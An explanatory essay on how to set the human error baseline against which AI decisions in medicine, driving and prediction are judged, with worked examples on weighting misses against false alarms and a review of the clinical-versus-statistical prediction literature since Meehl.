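# Which human error baseline AI decisions should be judged against

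## What an error baseline is and what has to be decided to set one

An error baseline is the level and mix of errors against which people judge whether a machine's errors are acceptable. People need one when a machine takes over a decision that trained people used to make, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, whether a defendant may go home before trial, or when a car should brake. Experts and machines both get some of these decisions wrong, so demanding no errors would rule out both. People have to decide instead how many errors, and of which kinds, are good enough. This question is not new. Rule-based programs have interpreted electrocardiograms for decades, according to *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* (2026), a survey of Swedish physicians and members of the public, though large language models have since brought AI into many more medical decisions.

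On the first day that staff at Bispebjerg-Frederiksberg Hospital in Copenhagen used an AI program to diagnose knee osteoarthritis from X-rays, a local expert thought it got the first patient wrong. The team had spent almost a year planning the workflow but had not set an acceptable error rate for the program, according to *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023). In an earlier validation, the program's error rate had been 13%. That is within the 10–14% range for human readers of knee X-rays when researchers measured them against experts, but at least twice the 3–6% human error rate found in studies of general X-ray work.

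The comparator is the person, group or existing service whose performance supplies the baseline. The reference standard is the source of the "right answer" used to count errors, such as a biopsy, a later outcome or a panel's verdict. *STARD 2015*, a set of reporting rules for studies of diagnostic tests, defines it as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition, and reserves the term "gold standard" for a method that is free of error (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015). A miss is a real case that the decision-maker fails to flag, and a false alarm is a flagged case that is not real. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that are flagged, and specificity is the share of cases without the condition that are left unflagged.

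The machine may be a statistical rule, meaning a fixed formula that combines data about a case into a prediction without human judgment, or a program trained on examples. It may decide alone or as half of a human-machine pair, in which a person decides with its advice or reviews its output. One reason to fix the baseline before the first mistake is that a mistake can change how people judge the machine. The Copenhagen team was surprised at how sceptical its own members became after one misread film. People also tend to avoid a machine, or judge it more harshly than a person, even when the person performs no better, and psychologists call this tendency algorithm aversion.

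One more idea turns two kinds of error into a single figure. Expected loss is the average cost of a decision-maker's errors, with each kind weighted by the harm it does. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, give the formula, which in words is:

expected loss per case = (cost of a miss × share of people who are ill × share of the ill who go unflagged) + (cost of a false alarm × share who are well × share of the well who get flagged)

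Only the ratio of the weights we give to a miss and a false alarm affects which decision-maker does better, so we can set the weight of a false alarm to 1 and the weight of a miss to *w*.

### A worked example

Suppose a clinic has 100 ill patients and 900 well ones. The average expert has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and so misses 20 of the ill patients and raises false alarms for 90 of the well ones. A machine has 90% sensitivity and 85% specificity. The best expert in the field has 92% on both.

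| | Misses | False alarms | Plain count of errors | Loss if a miss is as bad as ten false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average expert | 20 | 90 | 110 | 290 |
| Machine | 10 | 135 | 145 | 235 |
| Best expert | 8 | 72 | 80 | 152 |

If all errors count equally, the machine does worse than the average expert, with 145 errors against 110. If a miss is as bad as ten false alarms, the machine does better, with a weighted total of 235 against 290. If a miss is as bad as *w* false alarms, the two are equal when 20*w* + 90 = 10*w* + 135, which gives *w* = 4.5. The machine is therefore preferable to the average expert only for someone who thinks a miss is more than four and a half times as bad as a false alarm. The best expert makes fewer errors of both kinds than the machine, and so does better whatever the weight.

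A developer and a critic could disagree about whether this machine is "better than human" and both be telling the truth, because the phrase is incomplete until someone states five things: the comparator, the reference standard, the weights on misses and false alarms, the unit for counting errors, and the amount of proof required. The table varies only the comparator and the weights.

### Whose errors, and who says they are errors

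In *Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standards than Humans*, Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023) consider whether to compare medical AI with the best doctor, the worst, the average, or whoever is reasonably available. They choose the best clinician reasonably available to make the decision. They point out that an outstanding diagnostician cannot read every scan, and that some of the available clinicians may not be very accurate. They add that in practice this often means comparing the machine with whoever it replaced, which comes close to using the present service as the comparator. But in a hospital with weak staff, the person the machine replaced may be much worse than the best clinician the hospital could reasonably have found.

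The average expert's performance is easy to compute wrongly because experts differ in caution as well as skill. A more cautious doctor misses fewer cases but raises more false alarms. Suppose one reader has 95% sensitivity and 60% specificity, and an equally skilled colleague has the reverse. Averaging each measure separately gives 77.5% on both. But an equally skilled reader with an intermediate level of caution would score about 83% on both, under the usual assumption of bell-shaped curves, so the average describes a doctor worse than either of the real ones. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020), in *Docs are ROCs*, found this error in several prominent studies. In one, which compared a skin-cancer program with 22 dermatologists, only about four of the 22 were worse than the published average. When Oakden-Rayner and Palmer instead fitted a curve to the dermatologists' results, using data read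 off the published graph, the dermatologists scored 0.97 and the program 0.94, on a scale where 1 is perfect discrimination.

A baseline can also be higher than any single person's overall performance. In *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose research experiments, at least two human experts attempt each task and the best attempt becomes that task's baseline. The expert who does best on one task may do badly on the next, so there may be no one who performed at that level on every task. Road law uses the standard of a careful and competent driver, which is higher than the average of all drivers, including drunk ones. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, treat whether to exclude drunk drivers from the human figures as a policy decision, which seems right, since crash data can't settle it.

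Some AI systems do tasks that no person does, so there is no human error rate to compare them with. Sternini, Ravizza and Cabitza (2020), in *How accurate do you want it?*, reviewed 59 studies of medical AI and found that only 13 compared the program with people. None of the ten studies on detecting influenza outbreaks did. Individual doctors don't spot outbreaks from social media posts or search queries, so the natural comparison is with having no service at all, and the program has to do more good than harm.

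Given this variety, a reader learns little from the word "expert". *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' abilities in chemistry and biology, requires developers who use a human baseline to state at least how many people took part and what their qualifications were. Accuracy can vary greatly within one profession. In *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Models and Human Experts in Managing Dyslipidemia*, AI models answered 91% of questions on treating abnormal blood fats correctly, compared with 72% for professors, 50% for specialists and 21–32% for residents.

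That result also depends on its reference standard, a 2019 European guideline. The test measured agreement with that guideline, so remembering it well would help a lot. The guideline may have been in the models' training data, while the doctors had to recall it without the reference tools they would use at work.

Expert opinion is also an inconsistent reference standard. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) describes an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three academic urologists applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts to decide which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful. They reached only slight to fair agreement, so the auditor's measured accuracy depended on whose judgment was treated as correct. The paper's remedy is to separate matters of fact from matters of judgment. Whether a clinical note kept an instruction about emergency care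 has one answer, and a panel can settle disputes about it. For matters of judgment, it is fairer to test whether the AI's judgment falls within the range of clinicians' opinions, and where in that range.

A human reference standard also limits how good a machine can appear. If a panel of experts overlooks real disease and the machine finds it, the correct finding counts as a false alarm. Suppose that in the invented clinic, 20 of the machine's 135 false alarms were early cases that the reference standard had overlooked, and that neither human reader flagged any of them. After correction, the machine has 10 misses and 115 false alarms, for a total of 125 errors. The average expert has 40 misses and 90 false alarms, for a total of 130, and so does worse than the machine even when all errors count equally. The best expert, with 28 misses and 72 false alarms, still has fewer false alarms than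 the machine but now has more misses.

### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

Counting errors without weighting them treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) show algebraically that accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, ranks decision-makers exactly as expected loss does when the two errors are equally bad. They also used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine-learning conferences, and accuracy was the most common measure at two of them.

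In the invented clinic, weighting all errors equally gives an absurd result. A policy of sending all 1,000 patients home makes 100 errors, all of them misses, which is fewer errors than either the average expert or the machine makes. Any single pass mark for accuracy has the same problem. Sternini and colleagues propose, as a rough rule of thumb, that diagnostic AI should be right at least 83% of the time, which means being wrong about one time in six. The machine meets that standard with 85.5% accuracy, but so does sending everyone home, with 90%. Sternini and colleagues call equal weighting unrealistic in many cases, and their main proposal is to demand higher accuracy for graver conditions, but a higher pass mark still does not distinguish one kind of error from the other.

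Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers*, suggest asking a doctor how many men she would biopsy, at most, to find one high-grade prostate cancer. If she answers ten, she accepts nine needless biopsies for each cancer found, so she gives a missed cancer nine times the weight of a needless biopsy. In their imaginary group of 100 men, 25 have such a cancer. Biopsying everyone finds all 25 and causes 75 needless biopsies. Using a new blood marker to choose whom to biopsy would find 22 and cause 50 needless ones. The marker therefore spares 25 men a needless biopsy but misses three cancers, or about eight needless biopsies avoided per cancer missed. The doctor with a weight of nine should go on biopsying everyone. A doctor who would biopsy at most five men to find one cancer has a weight of four and should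 use the marker.

The same weight can be expressed as a risk threshold, the probability of illness at which it becomes worth acting. A threshold *t* implies a weight of (1 − *t*)/*t*, so acting at a 10% risk means a weight of nine. Institutions set such thresholds, often without mentioning weights. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, based its rules for suspected-cancer referrals on a 3% risk, with some exceptions. By the formula, that means accepting about 32 needless referrals for each cancer found. The committee considered financial costs as well as medical harm, so the figure reflects both.

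Weights are subjective, and people will disagree about them. Vickers and colleagues test a range of plausible weights to find out whether the disagreement changes the choice. In the invented clinic it often would not. Someone with a weight of six and someone with NICE's 32 would both pick the machine over the average expert.

### The unit and the amount of proof

The break-even weight of 4.5 applies to a clinic where 100 patients in 1,000 are ill. The machine's higher sensitivity helps only patients who are ill, and its lower specificity hurts only those who are well. If only 10 in 1,000 were ill, and the machine and the average expert each kept their current sensitivity and specificity, the break-even weight would rise to 49.5. A machine that is worth having in a specialist clinic may therefore do net harm in mass screening. Holding sensitivity and specificity constant is also an optimistic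 assumption, since, as Bossuyt and colleagues stress, both vary with how patients present and which tests they have already had.

Someone also has to decide what counts as an error. *Paper to Pixels* reports on CANDO, a program that marks pencil-and-paper tests for unilateral neglect, a condition in which patients fail to notice one side of space. When only perfect marking counted as correct, CANDO's accuracy ranged from about 75% to 97%. Allowing small scoring differences raised the lowest figure to about 95%. Counting only errors that changed a patient's diagnosis gave an accuracy of 93%. A rate per case also doesn't show the total number of errors. If a cheap machine leads the invented clinic to test 5,000 similar patients a year instead of 1,000, the false alarm rate stays the same but the number of false alarms rises from 135 to 675.

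Car safety is usually measured per mile, but the risk per mile depends on the road. Koopman and Widen cite figures from Pennsylvania in which deaths per mile differ about fivefold between the safest type of road and the most dangerous. A driverless car that kept to the safest roads could therefore look several times safer than the average human without driving any better. Totals can also hide who gets hurt. Koopman and Widen imagine road deaths falling by half while every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus, an outcome they doubt the public would accept. Machines can also fail together, because one faulty software update may reach a whole fleet at once, whereas human drivers' mistakes rarely coincide. Anyone concerned about the harm done in a single day, as well as the yearly average, needs to set a separate limit for it.

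Setting a baseline also requires deciding how sure to be that the machine meets it. A trial on the invented clinic's 1,000 patients includes only 100 ill ones, so chance leaves the machine's 90% sensitivity uncertain by about six percentage points either way. The best expert's 92% is well inside that range. A strict rule might require the machine to be clearly better than its comparator. A looser rule, common in clinical trials, sets a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest loss of performance against the comparator that the trial's designers agree in advance to tolerate. Someone who has to choose today, with no more data coming, does best to take the option with the lower expected loss, even if the difference is small.

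The rarer a harm is, the longer it takes to gather enough evidence to compare error rates. Koopman and Widen use a figure of roughly one death per 74 million miles driven on American roads. When they wrote, robotaxi companies were claiming one to three million miles each, and a meaningful comparison of deaths might need about a hundred times as many miles. Injuries and property damage are far more frequent, so they can be compared sooner, but Koopman and Widen were unsure how well a low rate of minor crashes would predict a low rate of fatal ones.

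## Arguments for the same, a stricter or a looser standard for machines

Even if a regulator has enough data to know a machine's expected loss, people disagree about how it should compare with a person's. Some would use the machine as soon as its expected loss is lower. Others want it to be lower by a wide margin, and a few would accept a machine that makes more errors than the expert it replaces.

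### The same standard

The argument for judging both alike runs as follows:

- Errors matter because of the harm they do, so the decision-maker with the lower expected loss is the better one to use.
- The machine has a lower expected loss than the person who would otherwise decide.
- Therefore the machine should decide.

In *The Ethics of Using or Not Using Statistical Prediction Rules*, the American psychologist Robyn Dawes applied this reasoning to his own profession. He questioned the belief, which professionals often hold, that they must exercise judgment when a decision is critical to someone else's life, citing roughly 150 studies on the superiority of statistical rules over intuitive judgment. He wrote that professionals should use a well-validated rule where it does better than they do at the decision in hand, "totally absenting themselves from the prediction". He also rejected the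 compromise of using the rule to inform one's intuition, at least in psychology. The philosophers Bishop and Trout agree, and think experts would sometimes do better to rely on a formula simple enough for a bright eight-year-old to work out.

The evidence in Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* concerns predicting a numerical outcome, such as a graduate student's average grade, from numerical data. Much of what a social worker learns on a home visit isn't numerical. A draft ethics report published by Allegheny County Analytics (2020) argues similarly that frontline workers hold tacit knowledge that is hard to turn into rules, and that they often have to interpret unclear rules themselves. The report accepts that statistical models are generally more accurate at difficult predictions, but adds that accuracy is far from the only measure of a system.

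Even if accuracy were the only measure, an expert who is less accurate than the rule overall could still be right in some of the cases where they disagree. Suppose a rule gets 800 yes-or-no cases out of 1,000 right and an expert gets 700. If she overrides the rule in 20 cases, where she knows something it doesn't take into account, and is right in 15 of them, the total rises to 810. If she overrides it in 200 cases and is right in 70, the total falls to 740. Dawes's advice to withdraw completely therefore depends on experts being bad at choosing when to override, which experiments would have to test.

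The second premise can also mislead by comparing the machine only with the present service when something better is available. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet of automated cars with a death rate 10% below that of human drivers, entirely because of automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. Suppose the older cars have 100 deaths over some distance, the automated ones have 90, and the same new cars driven by people have 80. The computer driver does better than the present fleet but leads to ten more deaths than selling the brakes alone. Someone who cares about expected loss should therefore choose the new cars with human drivers.

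### RAND's simulation of early deployment

On the same-standard view, regulators should allow driverless cars as soon as they are safer than the average driver. *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research institute RAND, estimates the harm from waiting longer. It compares allowing consumers to use the cars when they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

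The underlying model estimates road deaths year by year in a future with automated cars and a future without them. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, are explicit that it doesn't predict how fast the cars will spread or improve. The user supplies those figures, along with the growth in travel, changes in the safety of ordinary cars, the effect of automation on how much people drive, and whether cars already sold can receive upgrades. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of the 500 scenarios that Kalra and Groves examined:

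| | Early deployment | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Cars reach consumers | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Cars become nearly perfect | 2035 | By 2040 |
| Cars account for 80% of miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting did not lead to fewer long-run deaths in any of the scenarios. At best the totals were similar, and at worst waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

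This result depends on the assumption that the cars improve by driving on public roads in large numbers. If developers could make them nearly perfect within a few years using small test fleets, the wait would be short and would do little harm. *The Enemy of Good* says the two policies would have similar results under this condition, but calls it implausible. The result also depends on how slowly cars are replaced. In the two scenarios above, the cars become nearly perfect only about five years apart, but by 2040 the early-deployment fleet has had a twenty-year start in replacing human drivers.

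Nearly all of the 1.1 million lives saved come from later improvement, not from the initial 10% advantage. Road deaths in the United States were about 37,000 a year, so if automated cars drove a tenth of all miles and were 10% safer, they would save about 370 lives a year. The same arithmetic would support releasing cars that were 10% *more* dangerous than people, which would cause about 370 more deaths a year at first, as long as they improved as quickly. Koopman and Widen object to this kind of reasoning because it puts today's road users at risk for the benefit of future ones, who may never receive it. They cite a German government ethics commission, which in 2017 ruled out licensing automated cars unless they are expected to cause less harm than human driving. A person can accept RAND's simulation and still want that requirement, but would have to justify it on other grounds.

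It would also be very hard to tell when a car had become 10% safer. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) says a car would have to drive 482 million kilometres (about 300 million miles) without a fatal crash before anyone could be 99% confident that it was safer than a human driver. Showing an advantage of only 10% would take many more miles. At the American rate of about one death per 74 million miles, human drivers would have around 270 deaths in 20 billion miles, and a car that was 10% safer would have around 243. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty. Most of the evidence that the car had passed RAND's lower threshold would therefore come after its release.

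Kalra did not conclude that regulators should simply choose the lower threshold. She told RAND that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry and cost the most lives of all, and that the right answer was probably somewhere between just better than average and nearly perfect. (Her husband was president of a driverless vehicle company at the time, which RAND disclosed, adding that he had no influence on the work.)

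### A stricter standard

Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, calls a reduction in net harm "only the starting point, not the final answer". The argument for asking more of machines than of people is roughly this:

- A machine's errors do harm, or wrong people, in ways that an average error rate leaves out.
- Making clearly fewer errors than a person is the way to compensate for that.
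- Therefore a machine should have to beat the person by a margin.

There are at least six reasons to believe the first premise, and most have some merit. The second premise is weaker, because a problem with how errors are distributed often needs a remedy other than reducing their number.

**Shared errors.** One flaw in a program can affect every decision it makes. Koopman and Widen mention bad software updates, as well as power cuts that knock out traffic lights and overloaded mobile networks, either of which could disable hundreds of cars at once. To see how shared errors affect expected loss, suppose a health service reads 10,000 scans a day and gets 5% of them wrong on average. In one version, many readers make their mistakes independently. In the other, a single program reads every scan and gets 4% wrong on an ordinary day, but a fault raises that to 54% on one day in fifty. In both versions,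 staff can find and correct up to 600 errors a day before they cause harm.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on an ordinary day | About 500 | About 400 |
| Errors on the one bad day in fifty | About 500 | About 5,400 |
| Average errors per day | 500 | 500 |
| Average uncorrected errors per day | 0 | 96 |

The two versions would have the same expected loss if each error did the same harm regardless of what else went wrong that day, but here staff can cope with 500 errors and not with 5,400. Whether errors are shared also matters when one reader is supposed to catch another's mistakes. Two independent readers with 5% error rates will both be wrong on about 25 scans in 10,000, whereas a second copy of the same program will repeat all 500 errors. Real experts fall in between, since a faint tumour is hard for everyone to see and doctors learn from the same textbooks.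 Shared errors also have an advantage, because one repair can fix every copy.

Demanding a lower average wouldn't solve the problem. If the developer halved the program's errors on ordinary days, its average would fall from 500 to about 300, but the bad day would be just as bad and the 96 uncorrected errors would remain. Releasing updates gradually, or keeping a different system as a check, would do more. One good argument for a margin, however, is that a thirty-day trial is more likely than not to miss the bad day, and would then show an error rate of about 4% when the true rate is 5%. A regulator who suspects such a hidden failure has reason to demand a measured error rate well below the human one.

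**Errors no expert would make.** Koopman and Widen imagine pedestrian deaths falling by 90% while every remaining death involves an automated car rolling through a stop sign. Courts don't excuse a driver because of a good record. Koopman and Widen write that someone who saves a thousand lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". They want computer drivers to answer for negligence just as people do. But a court deciding who is liable for one crash has a different job from a regulator deciding whether to license the car. The regulator can be right to license a car that reduces deaths, even if a court later finds negligence in one of its crashes.

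Strange errors raise expected loss when other people can't anticipate them. In another of Koopman and Widen's examples, robotaxis brake for no visible reason, and other drivers rear-end them twice as often as they rear-end human-driven cars. The driver behind is legally to blame, so a count of only the crashes that are the robotaxis' fault would miss these collisions. Koopman and Widen would therefore require automated cars to do better than human drivers both on crashes that are their fault and on all crashes together. Counting all crashes includes the rear-end collisions without requiring anything of the machine that isn't required of a person.

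Total road deaths could fall while deaths among cyclists rise. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* credits this point to the philosopher Patrick Lin. A 2020 European Commission report, which Koopman and Widen cite, recommends that no category of road user should face more risk than before, even if the total falls.

No new technology could meet that condition for every individual. Jean-François Bonnefon, in *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?*, imagines human drivers killing seven people in a billion miles and automated cars killing five. Some of those five might have lived if they had been driving themselves. The condition is workable for groups, and the European Union's eventual ban on bull bars is a precedent. These metal guards on the front of some cars slightly protect the people inside but endanger pedestrians. A British study in 1996 attributed two or three extra pedestrian deaths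 a year to them.

Still, as Bonnefon points out, today's division of deaths between drivers, cyclists and pedestrians has no moral authority. It results from drivers' reflexes and the roads they drive on. Weighting the harm to each group seems better than keeping the present division. Koopman and Widen quote a researcher who doubts that the public would accept a car that killed 1,000 fewer occupants and 100 more pedestrians. To reject that car on grounds of expected loss, someone would have to think a pedestrian's death more than ten times as bad as an occupant's. It would usually be better to reprogram the car, for instance to leave pedestrians more room, even if that saved slightly fewer occupants.

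**Imposed risks.** In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr argued that society reaches an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and its dangers by trial and error, so accident records show what risks people will accept. He plotted the risk of death in various activities against their estimated benefit, with one curve for activities people choose and one for those they don't. From the gap between the curves, he concluded that the public accepts voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones.

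Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, repeated the calculation with Starr's data. His involuntary curve rested on four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so the position of that point was arbitrary. When Otway and Cohen fitted curves without it, the voluntary and involuntary lines crossed, so there was no constant ratio between them. The other points were also unreliable. For example, Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, but an equally reasonable method gave about $100. Otway and Cohen agreed that choice and control seem to affect which risks people accept, but called any specific ratio speculative.

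Starr also counted motor vehicles as an involuntary risk, while *Risk within Reason*, an essay on how society manages danger, lists cars among the voluntary ones. Each classification fits some people. A passenger may choose a driverless taxi and a pedestrian doesn't, but the pedestrian never chose the human drivers either. Similarly, few patients choose who reads their scan. The argument is strongest for people who have to give up control they now have, such as a driver whose next car has no steering wheel. Even a reliable ratio would describe what people accept, not what they ought to accept. *Risk within Reason* argues that society already gives too much weight to risks from new technologies and to risks from action rather than inaction.

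**Better-than-average people.** A car that is 10% safer than the average driver is more dangerous than a very good driver. Suppose half of all drivers have 4 crashes per million miles and the other half have 16, for an average of 10, and an automated car has 9. If everyone switches to the automated car, the average falls to 9, but the careful drivers' crash rate more than doubles. If only the dangerous half switch, the average falls to 6.5.

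This is a good objection to forcing everyone to switch, but a poor one to putting the car on sale. It is weak as practical advice because people don't know which half they belong to. Bonnefon and two colleagues found that 93% of the Americans they asked thought they were at least 10% safer than the average driver, so if people could choose, many of the dangerous drivers would keep driving. A car with 3 crashes per million miles would avoid this problem, since even the careful half would be safer in it. The better-than-average driver therefore provides an argument for a stricter standard only when a machine is compulsory or people can't avoid it.

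When a machine makes an error, there may be nobody to answer for it. Koopman and Widen describe a man asleep in a car that its maker has advertised as safe to nap in. The car runs a red light and kills a pedestrian, and the police arrest the sleeping man. They propose holding the manufacturer responsible under the ordinary law of negligence as well as product liability. Liability affects expected loss because victims without compensation are worse off, and a company that doesn't pay for its product's errors has less reason to prevent them. A lower error rate would not give the remaining victims anyone to sue, so the remedy is to settle liability before the cars go on sale.

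### A looser standard

Some people would accept a machine that makes more errors than an expert. Their reasoning goes:

- The right comparison is between everything that happens with the machine and everything that would happen without it.
- A cheap or fast machine can do more good overall despite making more errors.
- Therefore a higher error rate than the expert's is sometimes acceptable.

A looser standard is easiest to justify where there is no expert. In the invented clinic from the worked example, a cheap program with 70% sensitivity and 80% specificity would miss 30 ill patients and raise 180 false alarms, which is worse than the average expert on both counts. If a miss is as bad as ten false alarms, the program's loss is 480, compared with 290 for the expert and 1,000 if nobody looks at the patients. The program is better than having nobody as long as a miss is more than about 2.6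 times as bad as a false alarm.

The reply is that the lack of an expert may be temporary or deliberate. A health service that installs the program may stop trying to recruit a doctor, so the program replaces a doctor it might have hired. Anyone who accepts a weaker machine because no expert is available should say when they will compare it with humans again, and with which ones.

Mainz and colleagues make a more ambitious argument, which applies even where good doctors are available. Philosophers had mostly debated whether AI should have to be more transparent than people. Mainz and colleagues focus on accuracy instead, and give two reasons for sometimes accepting less of it from a machine than from a person.

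The first argument for a looser standard is that if a program is slightly less accurate than doctors but much cheaper, the hospital can spend the savings on other patients. Mainz and colleagues add that the savings have to produce a net gain in health, and that patients may be owed some minimum level of accuracy. It may also be wrong to let a few more people die of undetected stomach cancer so that many others recover a little better from broken ankles. They don't take a side on that, but say their argument works best when the program handles milder diseases and the money goes to more serious ones. Their examples don't really show accuracy being traded for savings. A study of diabetes screening in Singapore, for instance, projected savings of about $15 million a year by 2050, but with no loss of accuracy. The argument also fails if the hospital's owner keeps the money.

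Their other reason is speed, and it applies when delay is very harmful and unnecessary treatment does little harm. Sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection, meets both conditions. They report that each hour's delay in treatment raises the risk of death by roughly 8%, and that a program called Sepsis Watch can predict sepsis a median of five hours before it becomes clinically apparent. In an illustration with 100 patients, doctors make five misses and five false alarms, and the program makes ten of each. But fifteen of the doctors' patients die, the five they missed and ten they diagnosed correctly but too late. The program catches its cases early enough to save them all, so at most the ten it missed die.

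The illustration depends on every early diagnosis saving a life. If five of the patients the program diagnosed died anyway, it would lose its advantage. Mainz and colleagues also set aside antibiotic resistance, which they acknowledge could follow if many people received the drugs unnecessarily.

Mainz and colleagues show that a pass mark for accuracy can be the wrong test, but they give no reason to tolerate more harm from a machine than from a person. The program looks worse than the doctors only because "accuracy" counts a correct diagnosis as a success even when it comes too late. The program has ten deaths and the doctors have fifteen, so anyone who counts deaths will prefer the program under the same standard that applies to the doctors. The argument from cost is similar, except that it adds up the harm across a whole hospital instead of a single task.

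### When the machine becomes the standard

In *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, a 2019 article on American law, Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau argue that malpractice law will eventually make the machine, rather than the person, the baseline. A doctor is negligent if her work falls below the standard of care, and that standard changes with technology. They argue that once machines are demonstrably better at some kind of diagnosis, a hospital that relies on unaided doctors will fall below the standard. Patients harmed by a wrong diagnosis could then sue both the hospital and the doctor. Professionals would therefore have a legal duty to use the better rule, as well as the ethical duty that Dawes thought they had.

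If a doctor who used the machine overrode it and turned out to be wrong, she would have to explain in court why she had rejected the more reliable opinion. Froomkin and colleagues think this would discourage doctors from overriding it even when they had good grounds.

They don't welcome the result. At first, a doctor and a machine together may do better than either alone, because they make different kinds of mistake. As the machines improve, hospitals will need and train fewer specialists, and medicine may end up with what the article calls a diagnostic monoculture. If a machine consistently misreads a certain set of symptoms and doctors always follow its answer, the records used to train the next machine will contain no cases where someone tried a different diagnosis and the patient did better, so no one will be in a position to notice the error that doctors and machines share. The human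 baseline would also become less useful, because a machine could easily beat doctors who had lost their skills.

Froomkin and colleagues would change the law so that the standard of care requires meaningful participation by a doctor. They admit that this would be expensive, because the hospital would pay for both doctor and machine. If the doctor's involvement lowers the chance of a correct diagnosis, today's patient also bears a risk so that future patients can have better-checked machines. RAND's early deployment involves the same kind of trade between present risk and future benefit.

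*Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* (2016) makes the equivalent argument about driving. It argues that once automated cars are safer than human drivers, on sale and comparable in price, it will after a time become morally wrong to drive an ordinary car, and governments will be justified in banning the sale of ordinary cars. Sparrow and Howard, in *When human beings are like drunk robots*, also think that taking the life-saving argument seriously has radical implications for transport. But a ban applies to careful drivers as well as dangerous ones. In the example above, the car with 9 crashes per million miles is good enough to sell, yet forcing it on drivers who have only 4 would more than double their crash rate. The car with 3 would make even those drivers safer. Similarly, evidence that a machine beats the average doctor doesn't show that an unusually good diagnostician's patients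 would be better off if she deferred to it.

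## Studies comparing experts with statistical rules since 1954

When Dawes urged professionals to defer to statistical rules, he drew on research that another American psychologist, Paul Meehl, had made famous. In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl asked which of two ways of combining the facts about a person gives more accurate predictions. In one, a trained professional considers the facts and reaches a conclusion. In the other, someone puts the same facts into a formula or looks up what happened to similar people in the past.

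Meehl had in mind decisions such as whether to parole a prisoner, or whether to keep a depressed patient in hospital to prevent a suicide. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, stresses that the question covered only problems with a short list of possible outcomes and a fixed set of data that a formula could use. For those problems, Meehl answered that the formula would do at least as well as the professional. He thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions.

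At the time, many psychologists doubted that group statistics had any bearing on an individual. Recht quotes one of them, Gordon Allport, who argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular one doesn't have an 80% chance of reoffending. In Allport's view, he is certain either to reoffend or not to, depending on the pattern of his own life. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill replied to a similar objection in medicine by pointing out that doctors also choose treatments by what they have seen happen before, sometimes in only two or three patients. If Hill was right, experts and formulas both generalise from past cases, so it makes sense to count how often each is right.

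### What a fair test requires

*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces such counts back to 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 people on parole in Illinois. For each parolee, Burgess counted how many of 21 facts, such as age, type of crime and previous offences, were favourable. According to Recht, only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable facts offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Prison psychiatrists, who also made predictions, were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

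The undecided cases make this comparison unfair to the tally, which had to make a prediction for everyone, including the people the psychiatrists found hardest to judge. In their review, Grove and Meehl therefore excluded comparisons in which experts could pass on difficult cases and the formula couldn't. They also excluded studies in which each side had information the other lacked. In the remaining studies, the expert always had at least as much information as the formula, and usually more, so a lack of information can't explain any result in which the expert did worse.

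In a 1943 study by Theodore Sarbin, college counsellors predicted new students' grades after reading their test scores, school records, personality results and an eight-page form about their hobbies and home life, and then interviewing them. A formula that used only an aptitude score and the student's high school record predicted women's grades about as well as the counsellors did. It predicted men's grades better, explaining 8% more of the variation.

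A formula also has to predict cases that its designers didn't use to choose its weights, because weights can fit chance features of one sample and then do worse on the next. Someone also has to decide what actually happened in each case. In a 1941 study, a 30-item scale and a hospital's psychiatrists both predicted how 343 patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. According to figures that Grove and Meehl reproduce, the scale put about 81% of patients in the correct one of five outcome categories, and the psychiatrists about 45%. A staff meeting decided which category was correct. Grove and Meehl suspect that this inflated the psychiatrists' score, in which case the true gap was even wider.

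The items on that scale were impressions of the patient's history and character, of the sort psychiatrists formed every day. The scale replaced the psychiatrists' way of combining their observations, but they still had to make the observations. A modern program that reads X-rays both makes the observations and combines them. Studies in Meehl's tradition are therefore most relevant to AI systems that combine recorded facts, and less relevant to systems that make the observations a doctor would otherwise make.

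### Three meta-analyses

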